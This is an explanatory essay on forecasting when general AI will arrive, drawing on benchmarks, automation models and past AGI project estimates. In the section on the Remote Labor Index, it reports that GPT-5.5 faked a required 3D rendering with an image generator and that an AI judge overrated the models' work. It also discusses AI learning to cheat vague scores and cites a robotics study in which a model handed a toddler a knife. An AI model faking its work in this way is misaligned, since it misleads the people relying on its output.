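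Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

A simple model shows how both figures could be true. Suppose coding makes up a share c of the work behind a release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Then

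increase in releases = 1 / ((1 − c) + c / 2.8)

Releases would rise by a factor of 1.3 if c were about 36%. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and agree to ship it. This illustration is rough because 180% is the top of a range and some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases or projects that nobody needed.

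The reason the rest of the work is slow matters for forecasting general AI. If AI is bad at testing and planning, the gap in ability is real, because general AI would have to do that cognitive work. But if releases are waiting for a manager's approval, the delay has more to do with companies than with AI. The study's figures don't separate these causes, so they are better evidence about when AI will change the economy than about when it will be able to.

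### Language models that control robots

Until recently, physical skill looked like the clearest example of an ability language models lacked. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave them control of a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. It kept only the notes and code it had written during practice, so the test also measured a simple form of learning on the job. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 new scenes.

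Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracked five robotics benchmarks and counted the tasks that the best control system completed at least 80% of the time. The share of such tasks rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. Language models ranked first and second, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

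A model's score on a written test can greatly overstate how well it handles a messier version of the same task. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first through written descriptions and then by having them control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text but often misread their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models would behave in ordinary use.

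General AI has to do only cognitive work, so it could arrive before any of this is fixed. Full automation also requires physical work. Playground projects that, if progress continues at its pace since September, the best system will succeed at about 90% of the hardest tasks on one major real-robot benchmark by late 2027. Each task would take it minutes and cost around $12. If a person paid $30 an hour could do such a task in a minute, the labour would cost 50 cents, and the robot's cost would have to fall 24-fold to match. If it fell threefold each year, that would take nearly three years after the robots became capable. Manufacturers would then have to build enough robots to do the world's physical work.

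This helps explain why Erdil's median for full automation is as late as 2040. Even so, he told Patel that he expects AI to control robots well enough in 2027 to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. But predictions about household robots have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who thought in 1983 that the real market was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household would have a robot by 2020.

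### Why the gaps could delay general AI

Much of models' skill at maths and coding comes from reinforcement learning, which requires a score for every attempt. Programs can check proofs and run code quickly, but only a person can judge much other work, sometimes not until months later.

Developers get round this by paying for more checkable tasks. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a data industry worth about $10 billion that divides the economy into ever narrower kinds of work. For each kind, such as cross-border buyouts in private equity, a company hires an expert to design a simulated workplace, a task and the criteria for success.

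How long this method takes depends on how far each skill carries over to other tasks. As an invented example, suppose cognitive work consists of 20,000 kinds of task, each needs its own simulated workplace, and developers add 2,000 workplaces a year. They would need ten years, or about 3.4 if the number they add doubled annually. If each workplace also taught the skills for four other kinds of task, 4,000 workplaces would be enough, which would take two years at the constant rate or a year and a half with doubling. Any forecaster who expects general AI to come from this method therefore has to assume how far skills carry over.

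In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes what could happen if carry-over between tasks stays weak. AI would be extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment but still fall short in the real world. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation, but it is his default explanation if superintelligence has not transformed the world by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees and adds that a model's weakest skills hold it back. He says people are amazed by each new model, then find its limits after about a month, and he finds it hard to predict how many more times that will happen.

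Learning on the job could be a harder problem still. Patel (2025) called it a huge bottleneck in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, after finding that models struggled even with small, self-contained language tasks for his podcast. Later that year, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If a worker needs months of feedback from customers and colleagues to become good at a job, AI may also need time in real jobs, and faster computers would not make customers respond sooner.

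Later evidence has weakened this case but not refuted it. Models have advanced quickly on freelance projects and robot control, where there was little sign of progress in 2025. But neither test measures how a model performs over months of work for the same employer.

### What carries over from narrow work

The history of AI is encouraging because some methods developed for narrow tasks have proved useful more widely. As Patel points out, researchers invented the Transformer to improve machine translation, and it proved just as good at generating other text and images. Reasoning models were developed on school maths and simple coding problems, and they are now useful in many fields.

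These examples show that methods carry over to new tasks, but not that skills do. Learning to translate did not teach the Transformer to draw. Developers had to train it on images, which was possible because the internet had plenty of them. A general method helps less with work that leaves few records, such as negotiating with a supplier over several months.

The robot results come closer to showing that skills themselves carry over. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models did, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. It beat most of the specialised systems on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-arm robot from camera images. Some of this ability must come from knowledge of text, code and pictures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers the model's gain on the Remote Labor Index especially important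 because it means the model can do work that AI previously could not. On several other benchmarks, Fable 5.2 barely improved on Opus 5.5, so even a large general advance can be uneven.

### From AI research to general AI

If AI became good enough at AI research, it could find the methods that produce a more general system, so it might not need to improve at every kind of work directly. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, uses this argument to explain why his forecast changed abruptly. Earlier in the year, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

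Patel argues that AI has become very good at mathematics, where it can check its answers. Toby Ord objects that AI has shown little sign of being able to ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training method produces a better model, which they can test by experiment. Patel therefore expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Companies already report that AI is speeding up their research.

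Automating AI research could lead to AI that can do everything else. GPT-6 is still narrow in Patel's view, but it is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything. If automated research made that much progress in a single year, the resulting system could be general in the way people are. Kokotajlo similarly told Patel that limitations such as needing too much data would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI had taken over the research.

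This step is weaker than the one before it. The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 took about six years, and GPT-6 still could not edit Patel's videos, so it is unclear why another advance of the same size should be enough. AI research is also harder to check than a proof, because some of the most valuable methods show their benefits only in very large and expensive training runs. Still, the argument requires only that research can find what today's models lack and that AI can do that research, so today's models need not be general themselves.

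Cindy Wu, in a post that Patel discussed later in November, objected that this skips the hardest part. Before AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that rises only when the AI gets better at what people want. For vague goals, this takes data and carefully built environments. Without them, the AI learns to cheat. Wu thinks turning vague goals into such scores is most of the work of building AGI.

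Patel answered that good measures of general progress already exist. One is how well a model predicts unseen text, which is the goal of pre-training. Others are how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open maths problems it can solve, and how fast a model trained only on text written by 1700 could work out general relativity. A better learning method should improve many of these at once, so researchers can recognise it without a separate score for every job. Patel also argued that AI could produce much of the necessary data, since past improvements had not needed experts in other fields.

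Text prediction is the best measure on Patel's list for automated research, because it takes few resources to measure and is hard to fake. But improving text prediction has already produced models with large gaps in ability, so a better score does not guarantee that those gaps will close. Speed at learning a new game is closer to what an employee needs, and the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles already test something similar, but researchers cannot use a game to determine whether a model will learn a client's taste.

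The Center for AI Safety unintentionally tested Wu's point when it tried to replace the Remote Labor Index's human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its scores matched human ratings of older models, then used the judge on newer ones.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
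| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge failed partly because checking a project requires the same computer skills as doing it. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom when it should have rendered its own crude 3D model. An evaluator could catch this only by opening the 3D model. Training an AI to satisfy such a judge would probably make its fakes more convincing.

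The same experiment gives Patel some support. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order even though its scores were far too high, and a researcher comparing two training methods mainly needs to know which is better. Wu's objection is stronger when developers train directly on the measure than when they use it only to compare methods. Automated research would do both, so people might still have to check the results on messy work, which would slow the research down.

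### How an assumed gap changes the date

A forecaster can treat the gap as a delay after a narrow milestone. Let G be the number of years the remaining progress would take at today's pace, s the factor by which automated research speeds it up, and L any time that no speed-up can shorten, such as waiting for results from real jobs. Then

delay = G / s + L

The table assumes that AI takes over AI research at the end of 2027 and that L is zero.

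| Remaining progress at today's pace | No speed-up | Twice as fast | Six times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | End of 2030 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2028 |
| 6 years | End of 2033 | End of 2030 | End of 2028 |
| 15 years | End of 2042 | Mid-2035 | Mid-2030 |

Patel's scenario, in which AI repeats the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in a year, corresponds to the middle row and last column. Mowshowitz also expects that once AI can take over AI research, AI that can do all white-collar work will follow quickly. A long delay between the two would require a large gap in ability, a small speed-up in research, or steps that faster research cannot shorten.

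If two of the six years in the middle row consisted of learning that only real work can provide, a sixfold speed-up in research would shorten only the other four. The delay would be 2 + 4/6, or about 2.7 years, and general AI would arrive in the second half of 2030. It could not arrive before the end of 2029, however fast research became.

The alternative is to assume that general AI needs more effective compute than the narrow milestone. By the basic formula, needing a thousand times more adds 2.8 years if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and 8.5 years if it grows 2.25-fold, the lower of the two slowdown rates considered earlier. This assumption suits gaps that narrow steadily as models improve, as the gap on freelance projects seems to be doing. A delay better suits a missing method, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job, because more compute might not supply it.

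The choice also determines how a forecaster should react to news. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index are a good reason to assume a smaller compute requirement, but a much weaker reason to shorten L. Agents are given one project at a time, so the index doesn't measure whether an agent would do better work for the same client six months later.

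## What a shrinking list of human advantages shows

The list of tasks that people do better than AI has shrunk, but the number already crossed off is a poor guide to how long the rest will take. This weakens a common argument that general AI must be close, which relies on the shrinking list rather than on estimates of compute or task length.

### When nobody can add to the list

The strongest version of the argument treats an empty list as proof that AGI has arrived. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that AGI will be here when people can no longer create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". According to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, also holds that AGI has not arrived as long as anyone can find such a task.

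Shane Legg's definition of AGI leads to a similar test. He defines it as AI that does better than a typical person on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do, according to Gary Marcus's *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies' claims, objects that this changes the definition he and Legg had discussed a year earlier.

People can apply Chollet's test without agreeing on what intelligence is, and a single example is enough to show that AI falls short. But the test covers only what ordinary people find easy, while general AI also has to do work that takes people years to learn. People might also fail to find counterexamples because they looked mainly among short puzzles, which are much easier to write than realistic year-long jobs.

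### Three puzzle tests in two years

In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the private version scored 97% and 98%. Language models' scores rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

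ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but is harder for AI. Chollet had warned that o3 might score under 30%, and in April 2025 it scored 3%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025) presents this as strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. By that December, the best commercial model had reached 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). A year later, the winning entry in a public competition scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

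ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means completing every level with no more actions than people need. When the test launched in March 2026, frontier AI scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026).

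| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) | More than four years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, April 2025) | 91% (competition winner, December 2026) | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.26% (March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Under six months |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | No score at launch | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Under six months after launch |

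In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one.

AI is now beating these tests faster than people can prepare new ones. Chollet's team began work on ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, about three years before its release, and AI beat it less than two years after that. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will concentrate on tasks that require new ideas. Coming up with new ideas is not easy for most people, and if they struggle with these tasks too, the series will have moved away from Chollet's original test, perhaps because simple puzzles that defeat AI have become hard to find.

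The scores also rose in jumps. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's best score went from 7.78% in July to 62.7% in early September, then gained fewer than eight points by November. A likely reason is that many tasks depended on the same missing ability. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% in the spring, and that an analysis of 160 of their games found three recurring kinds of error. Chollet similarly attributed o3's success to a new ability to combine what it knew into new procedures while solving a problem. He thought more compute would not have given GPT-4 this ability.

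A list of a thousand tasks may therefore contain only a few separate obstacles. If developers overcome one, hundreds of tasks could come off the list within months; otherwise they could remain for years. This is also why the 3% score in 2025 was such poor evidence for a late date.

### What a perfect score leaves open

In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Across the six levels of reasoning effort reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup and at least 96.7% on the adapted one. The adapted scores show that Astra could work out the games, so its main difficulty on the standard setup was keeping track of what it had learned.

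Better software had already greatly raised the scores of weaker models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved when the software kept its reasoning and condensed its history. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. This brought Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to 99% on the public set of games without further training. So some human advantages were on the list in July only because nobody had yet given existing models the right tools.

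The adapted setup is more realistic for forecasting what companies will be able to do with AI, because companies will give their models whatever memory works best. ARC Prize nevertheless expects a future AGI to succeed on the standard setup too. The standard setup is closer to a test of deciding what is worth writing down, which an employee has to do over months of work. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on the standard setup in December, at 81.2%.

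The 100% score for people on ARC-AGI-2 is a group result. Between two and ten people attempted each task, and the designers kept tasks that at least two of them solved. The average person scored 60%, so AI overtook the typical person well before it reached 91%. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed a level, which leaves out those who gave up. Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

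Narrow systems can also do well on these tests. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, more than ten times o3's score. A model that small is not much use for ordinary work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same competition, from an openly available model running offline on a single graphics card. Frieder credits many separate choices in design and training, many of them specific to the competition. When developers work this hard on one test, success on it is weaker evidence of ability elsewhere.

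People looking at the same results disagree about whether AGI has arrived. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached it, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize called Astra's result on its games a major milestone but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expected the model to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended work. The evidence so far favours Marcus, since Astra completed only about 21% of projects on the Remote Labor Index.

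### How much is left

The share of tasks left to humans depends on how the forecaster divides a job. Suppose a video editor's job consists of adding captions, correcting colours, cutting out mistakes and choosing which moments to keep, and AI can do everything except the last. A quarter of the tasks are left. If someone divides the first three into 19 smaller tasks, only 5% are left, although AI has learned nothing new. If choosing the moments takes half of the editor's time, half of the work is left when measured by time.

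Researchers have tried to avoid this by testing the abilities behind the tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a psychological theory of human abilities to divide up what it tests, and adapts the tests that psychologists give people. A score of 100% means matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. At the time, AI could solve roughly half of the assessments, many of which are simple for people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, propose another framework based on human cognitive abilities. They write that there is not yet a clear way to measure progress towards AGI.

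These divisions are less arbitrary than a list of tasks, but the total score still depends on how much weight each ability gets. A model that scores 95% because it lacks only long-term memory might still be unable to do most jobs.

The way people divide work may also help explain the 69-year gap in Katja Grace's 2023 survey between the forecast dates for machines outperforming people at every task and for the full automation of labour. The researchers who answered the question about labour had first considered particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. Either date could be more accurate, because thinking about the last job draws attention to real obstacles but makes it easy to forget that one new method might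 remove several of them.

### Rare situations and driverless cars

The last tasks left to automate can be the hardest because they seldom come up. In October 2010, Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered more than 140,000 miles, with a person at the wheel ready to take over. The cars could already do most of what drivers do in a normal hour. Ten years later, Waymo, which grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix, at first in only part of the metropolitan area.

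The last part took so long because even a car that handles 99.9% of miles by itself fails too often. It needs help once every 1,000 miles, so someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would have to step in 13 times a year. For the car to need help only once in a million miles, its failure rate has to fall another thousandfold. That improvement would be invisible on a chart of the share of miles the car can handle, because the share rises only from 99.9% to 99.9999%. Developers also learn slowly about situations that occur once in a million miles, since they have to drive or simulate many miles to encounter them.

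The comparison with driverless cars is too pessimistic for much office work. A colleague can usually correct a faulty report, but a passenger can't undo a crash, so AI can take over a lot of cognitive work with a much higher failure rate than a driverless car can have. The comparison fits better where mistakes are serious or hard to notice, as in planning surgery or securing a bank's software, and general AI would have to do those jobs too.

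### Work that nobody can specify

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects people to keep important work even as AI takes over most of what they do now. He told a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. In the published talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he compares AI with technologies such as electricity, whose economic effects came long after the discoveries.

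In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan says he expects AI to do any task that people can specify precisely. He expects people to keep what he calls interstitial tasks, which lack a precise specification and may include working out what to do next. He thinks people are unlikely to leave these to AI because of "unknown unknowns".

If Narayanan is right, the list of human advantages is misleading. People have to specify a task before they can list it and test AI on it, so the list consists of the tasks he expects AI to take over. It could become empty while people still had a great deal of work to do.

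ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against the idea that AI needs a precise specification, because the models had to find the goal themselves. But the designers gave each game a definite goal, and the player could tell when it had completed a level. A manager deciding which product to develop next may not find out for years whether the choice was right.

Narayanan's claim is also hard to test, because whenever AI takes over a vague task, someone can say that the task must have been specifiable. To make the claim testable, he would have to name some interstitial tasks in advance and say what result would change his mind.

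Narayanan expects people to keep this work mostly because they will not trust AI with it. They might not trust AI even if it did the work better, so his argument supports late economic effects more strongly than a late date for general AI. He also says that his view holds only until some discontinuity occurs, for example from AI improving itself, and many forecasters who give early dates expect that to happen.

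### From half of the tasks to nearly all of them

Thomas Kwa's model for METR puts the shrinking list into an equation, with AI research as the list. Let f be the share of research tasks that AI can do, E the effective compute of the best model, and H the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of them. Then

f / (1 − f) = (E / H)^v

The left side is the ratio of tasks AI can do to tasks it cannot. It equals 1 when f is 50% and 99 when f is 99%. The exponent v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Going from 50% to 99% automation therefore takes 99^(1/v) times as much effective compute.

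Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, and describes his inputs as educated guesses. The table shows both ends of the range if effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, the product of Kwa's starting rates of 5-fold for algorithms and 2.6-fold for compute. Each wait starts when AI can do half of the tasks.

| Share automated | Extra effective compute, quick (1/v = 1.5) | Wait | Extra effective compute, slow (1/v = 4.2) | Wait | Speed-up limit |
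|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | None | None | None | 2× |
| 90% | 27× | 1.3 years | 10,000× | 3.6 years | 10× |
| 99% | 1,000× | 2.7 years | 240 million× | 7.5 years | 100× |
| 99.9% | 32,000× | 4.0 years | 4 trillion× | 11.3 years | 1,000× |

Going from 90% to 99% takes slightly longer than going from 50% to 90%. Anyone who tracked only the percentage would think progress was stalling, even though AI was improving at a constant rate. The estimated waits also depend heavily on v. Kwa mentions that David Rein thinks 1/v is at least 2.1, which would raise the shortest wait for 99% from 2.7 years to 3.8.

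The last column gives the most that automation could speed up the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 99 days' worth of it almost instantly. One day of human work remains, so the project can go at most 100 times faster. In general,

speed-up limit = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating the first half of the tasks only doubles the speed. Going from 98% to 99% also doubles it, from 50 times to 100, so the last few tasks can limit the overall speed. In practice, the speed-up could fall well short of the limit. Kwa's model assumes that every researcher moves to the tasks that AI cannot do, but if the remaining task is deciding which experiment to run, a hundred times as many people will not make it a hundred times faster.

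The limit could also be too strict. It assumes that the remaining tasks are all necessary and that nothing can replace them. For example, AI might make up for poor judgement by running many more experiments, if it had enough chips. Kwa made the strict assumption to keep the forecast cautious.

Kwa was also being cautious when he chose a curve that never reaches 100%. In the AI Futures Model, the equivalent curve for coding approaches 105%, so AI can do every coding task once it is capable enough. Kwa calls that number somewhat arbitrary. If his own curve had the same ceiling, AI would be able to do all research tasks between 1.8 and 5.1 years after it could do half of them, but on the curve he chose, it never could. Data on the early part of the curve would hardly help a forecaster choose between the two ceilings.

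Data could narrow down v, however. One of Kwa's suggestions is to count the things AI automates each year, which would turn the shrinking list into a useful measurement. This would work best with a large sample of real research tasks, chosen in advance and never redefined. If AI went from automating half of them to 73% in a year, and the odds kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 99% about 3.6 years later. If it went from half to 90%, it would take about another 1.1 years. AI did very little AI research before 2025, so there is still little history for estimating the rate.

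## How much work a ten-year project would have to do

One common argument for an early date assumes that somebody knows how much work it would take to build general AI. The argument treats general AI as an engineering project. If a good team could build it in ten years, it should arrive about ten years after somebody funds the team.

Planners usually estimate a project by listing its parts and the effort each will take. The total is reliable only if the list is nearly complete and no part of unknown size could outweigh the rest. Suppose nine parts of a project take 10 person-years each, and the tenth is a research problem that might take 10, 100 or 1,000. A team of 30 would need about 3, 6 or 36 years. If the nine familiar parts all took twice as long as planned, that would add only three years, so planning them more carefully would barely narrow the estimate.

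Dividing by 30 also assumes that the whole team can work on the hard part at once. If only five people can usefully work on it, 1,000 person-years of research takes 200 years.

### OpenCog's budget

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, leads OpenCog, an open-source project that combines several kinds of reasoning and learning in one design. In an early online discussion, he thought it reasonably likely that the design could produce human-level AGI in three to ten years. He also thought that $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether the design was good enough, and that $1.5 million a year might bring amazing results within three years.

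Goertzel said he had no rigorous calculation behind his estimate of three to ten years. He would consider the work about equally worthwhile if the estimate were wrong by a factor of five, and would reconsider only if it were wrong by a factor of ten. That is a sensible way to decide whether to start a project, but a fivefold error would make the range 15 to 50 years, so the estimate is of little use for predicting a date.

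In 2010 he outlined a team of 33: ten AI programmers, five people each for infrastructure, robotics and virtual worlds, five support staff and three leaders. At an average of $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year, or about $5 million with hardware and an office. Over five years that comes to $25 million and 165 person-years.

Goertzel's budget gives much more detail about staff than about the research problems. He expected the project to take five years, or possibly as few as three or as many as eight, and multiplied the annual cost by five to get $25 million. That total assumes the five-year estimate, so it is not evidence for it. He mentioned several unsolved research problems, each about the size of a PhD thesis, but gave no separate figure for any of them. He estimated that roughly 40% of the design was finished, and warned that 40% of a brain does not have 40% of a brain's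 abilities.

The budget also covered only an "AGI toddler", a system with a small child's general abilities in a robot or a virtual world. Goertzel thought the step from there to an AI scientist might not take much longer, but it had no budget of its own. OpenCog's roadmap put full human-level AGI in 2019–2021, and one of OpenCog's developers gave that date about a 12% chance.

The date passed without AGI, but OpenCog never got the money, so the missed date is weak evidence against its budget estimate. The companies that have since made the most progress used a different method and spent far more. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends $25 million on compute and infrastructure about every six hours.

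By 2017 OpenCog's developers were more cautious. Pell (2017), in *How big is an AGI*, asked them how many person-years it would take to build the outlines of an AGI system. Linas Vepstas answered that the next few hurdles would take dozens of person-years. Vepstas knew what code and research the next two cycles needed but not what would come after them, because that depended on how the research turned out. Vepstas added that since the 1970s it had seemed as if only a few hurdles remained.

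This estimate is better than the 2010 budget, even though it gives no total. Pell wished that a large company or a military agency would pay for 100 people for five years, or 500 person-years. That is many times what Vepstas needed for the next few hurdles, but nobody could tell whether it would be enough for the rest.

### Cyc's encyclopedia

Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984, had a much better plan. Lenat thought AI programs failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that nobody can be in two places at once. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a plan to write this knowledge into a computer by hand over about a decade, working through an encyclopedia and adding whatever each article assumed its readers already knew.

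Their estimate of the effort is easy to check. A one-volume desk encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. If a trained worker enters one paragraph a day and works 200 days a year, the job takes 150 person-years, or ten years for a team of 15. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of book. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had nine times as many articles, and they were about five times as long, so entering it at the same speed would have taken 6,750 person-years.

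The uncertain part of the estimate was how many common-sense entries the articles would require. In autumn 1985, an average article required dozens of new ones. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after the first few thousand articles, this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles. If each entry took an hour, 30,000 articles would need less than two person-years of extra work at the lower rate. They would need about 450 person-years at two dozen entries per article, three times the original estimate.

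Lenat and colleagues recognised this risk and planned to track the rate. They set eight goals, said how they would measure progress towards each, and for nearly all of them said what they would do if they failed. If they could not represent at least one example of each of about 400 kinds of article within a few years, they would rethink the entire project.

The project still took far more work than expected. In *CYC*, Lenat and Guha (1990) reviewed the first five years and argued that the project might conclude after five more. By 2017, Cyc had taken well over 1,000 person-years, and a later estimate is 2,000 person-years and $200 million. These totals are about 7 and 13 times the original estimate of 150 person-years, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The original estimate covered only the workers entering articles, not the researchers' slower early work, and Cyc went on to collect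 far more knowledge than a desk encyclopedia holds.

Lenat made a more serious error about what the work would achieve. He expected that a system with enough common sense would start to learn for itself by reading, but Cyc grew to tens of millions of facts and rules without becoming a general AI. Even a perfect estimate of how long the data entry would take would have given the wrong date, because it left out whatever else general AI needed.

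Japan's Fifth Generation project had a similar problem, although it kept closer to its schedule. The government started it in 1982 as a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language, and spent more than $400 million on it. By 1992, its engineers had built parallel computers that ran logic programs quickly, but not machines with the general abilities that had attracted attention to the project. The engineers could plan the hardware work, but nobody could say how long it would take to get from fast logical inference to understanding language, because nobody knew how to do it.

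### Karpathy's decade

A more recent ten-year estimate came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. In October 2025 he predicted a "decade of agents", where agents are AI that a company could use much like an employee or an intern. According to Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, he thought the agents of the time were not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input, were poor at using computers and could not remember what people told them. He expected fixing these problems to take about a decade.

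Patel asked why it would take ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy answered that he had watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years and had seen how they turned out. The problems seemed to him solvable but difficult, and on average "it just feels like a decade to me". He had a list of parts, but he based the ten years on his general impression rather than on adding up the effort each part would take.

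His career shows how such a list can miss its largest item. In OpenAI's early years he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, which he now thinks was far too early. An agent that clicks at random almost never succeeds, so it has little to learn from, and today's computer-using agents work because developers build them on language models. A plan for such agents written at the time would probably have included better training environments and faster learning methods, but not several years of building language models first.

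Karpathy described work on reliability as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9% (quoted in *Andrej Karpathy*, a forum discussion of the interview). His team at Tesla added two or three nines in about five years, a pace that would add four to six in a decade. Ten years is therefore plausible for agents that need a self-driving car's reliability, but an agent that needs only two more nines would take three to five years.

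He later called ten years "a very bullish timeline for AGI" in a post quoted in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025).

Within months he had changed his mind about part of the list. In March 2026 he told an interviewer that he had probably not typed a line of code since December, according to Fortune (2026). The share of his code written by agents had risen that December from about 20% to 80%. The Decoder reports that he thought the agents had crossed a threshold of coherence that month, and that their intelligence suddenly felt well ahead of the tools and working habits around them. He does not seem to have given a new date for the whole list.

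In the year since the interview, AI has improved rapidly at using computers but much less at learning from an employer over months. If the four parts could be done in parallel, the project would take as long as its slowest part. Finishing the other three early would not change the completion date, although it would free more people to work on the slowest.

### A prior for work that nobody can list

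Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, the modified version of Laplace's rule mentioned earlier, do not use a list. Open Philanthropy explains that the aim is to find what someone should believe if they went into isolation when AI research began in 1956 and have since learned only how much effort goes into the field and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

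After N failed trials, such as years of research that did not produce AGI, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 / (N + m)

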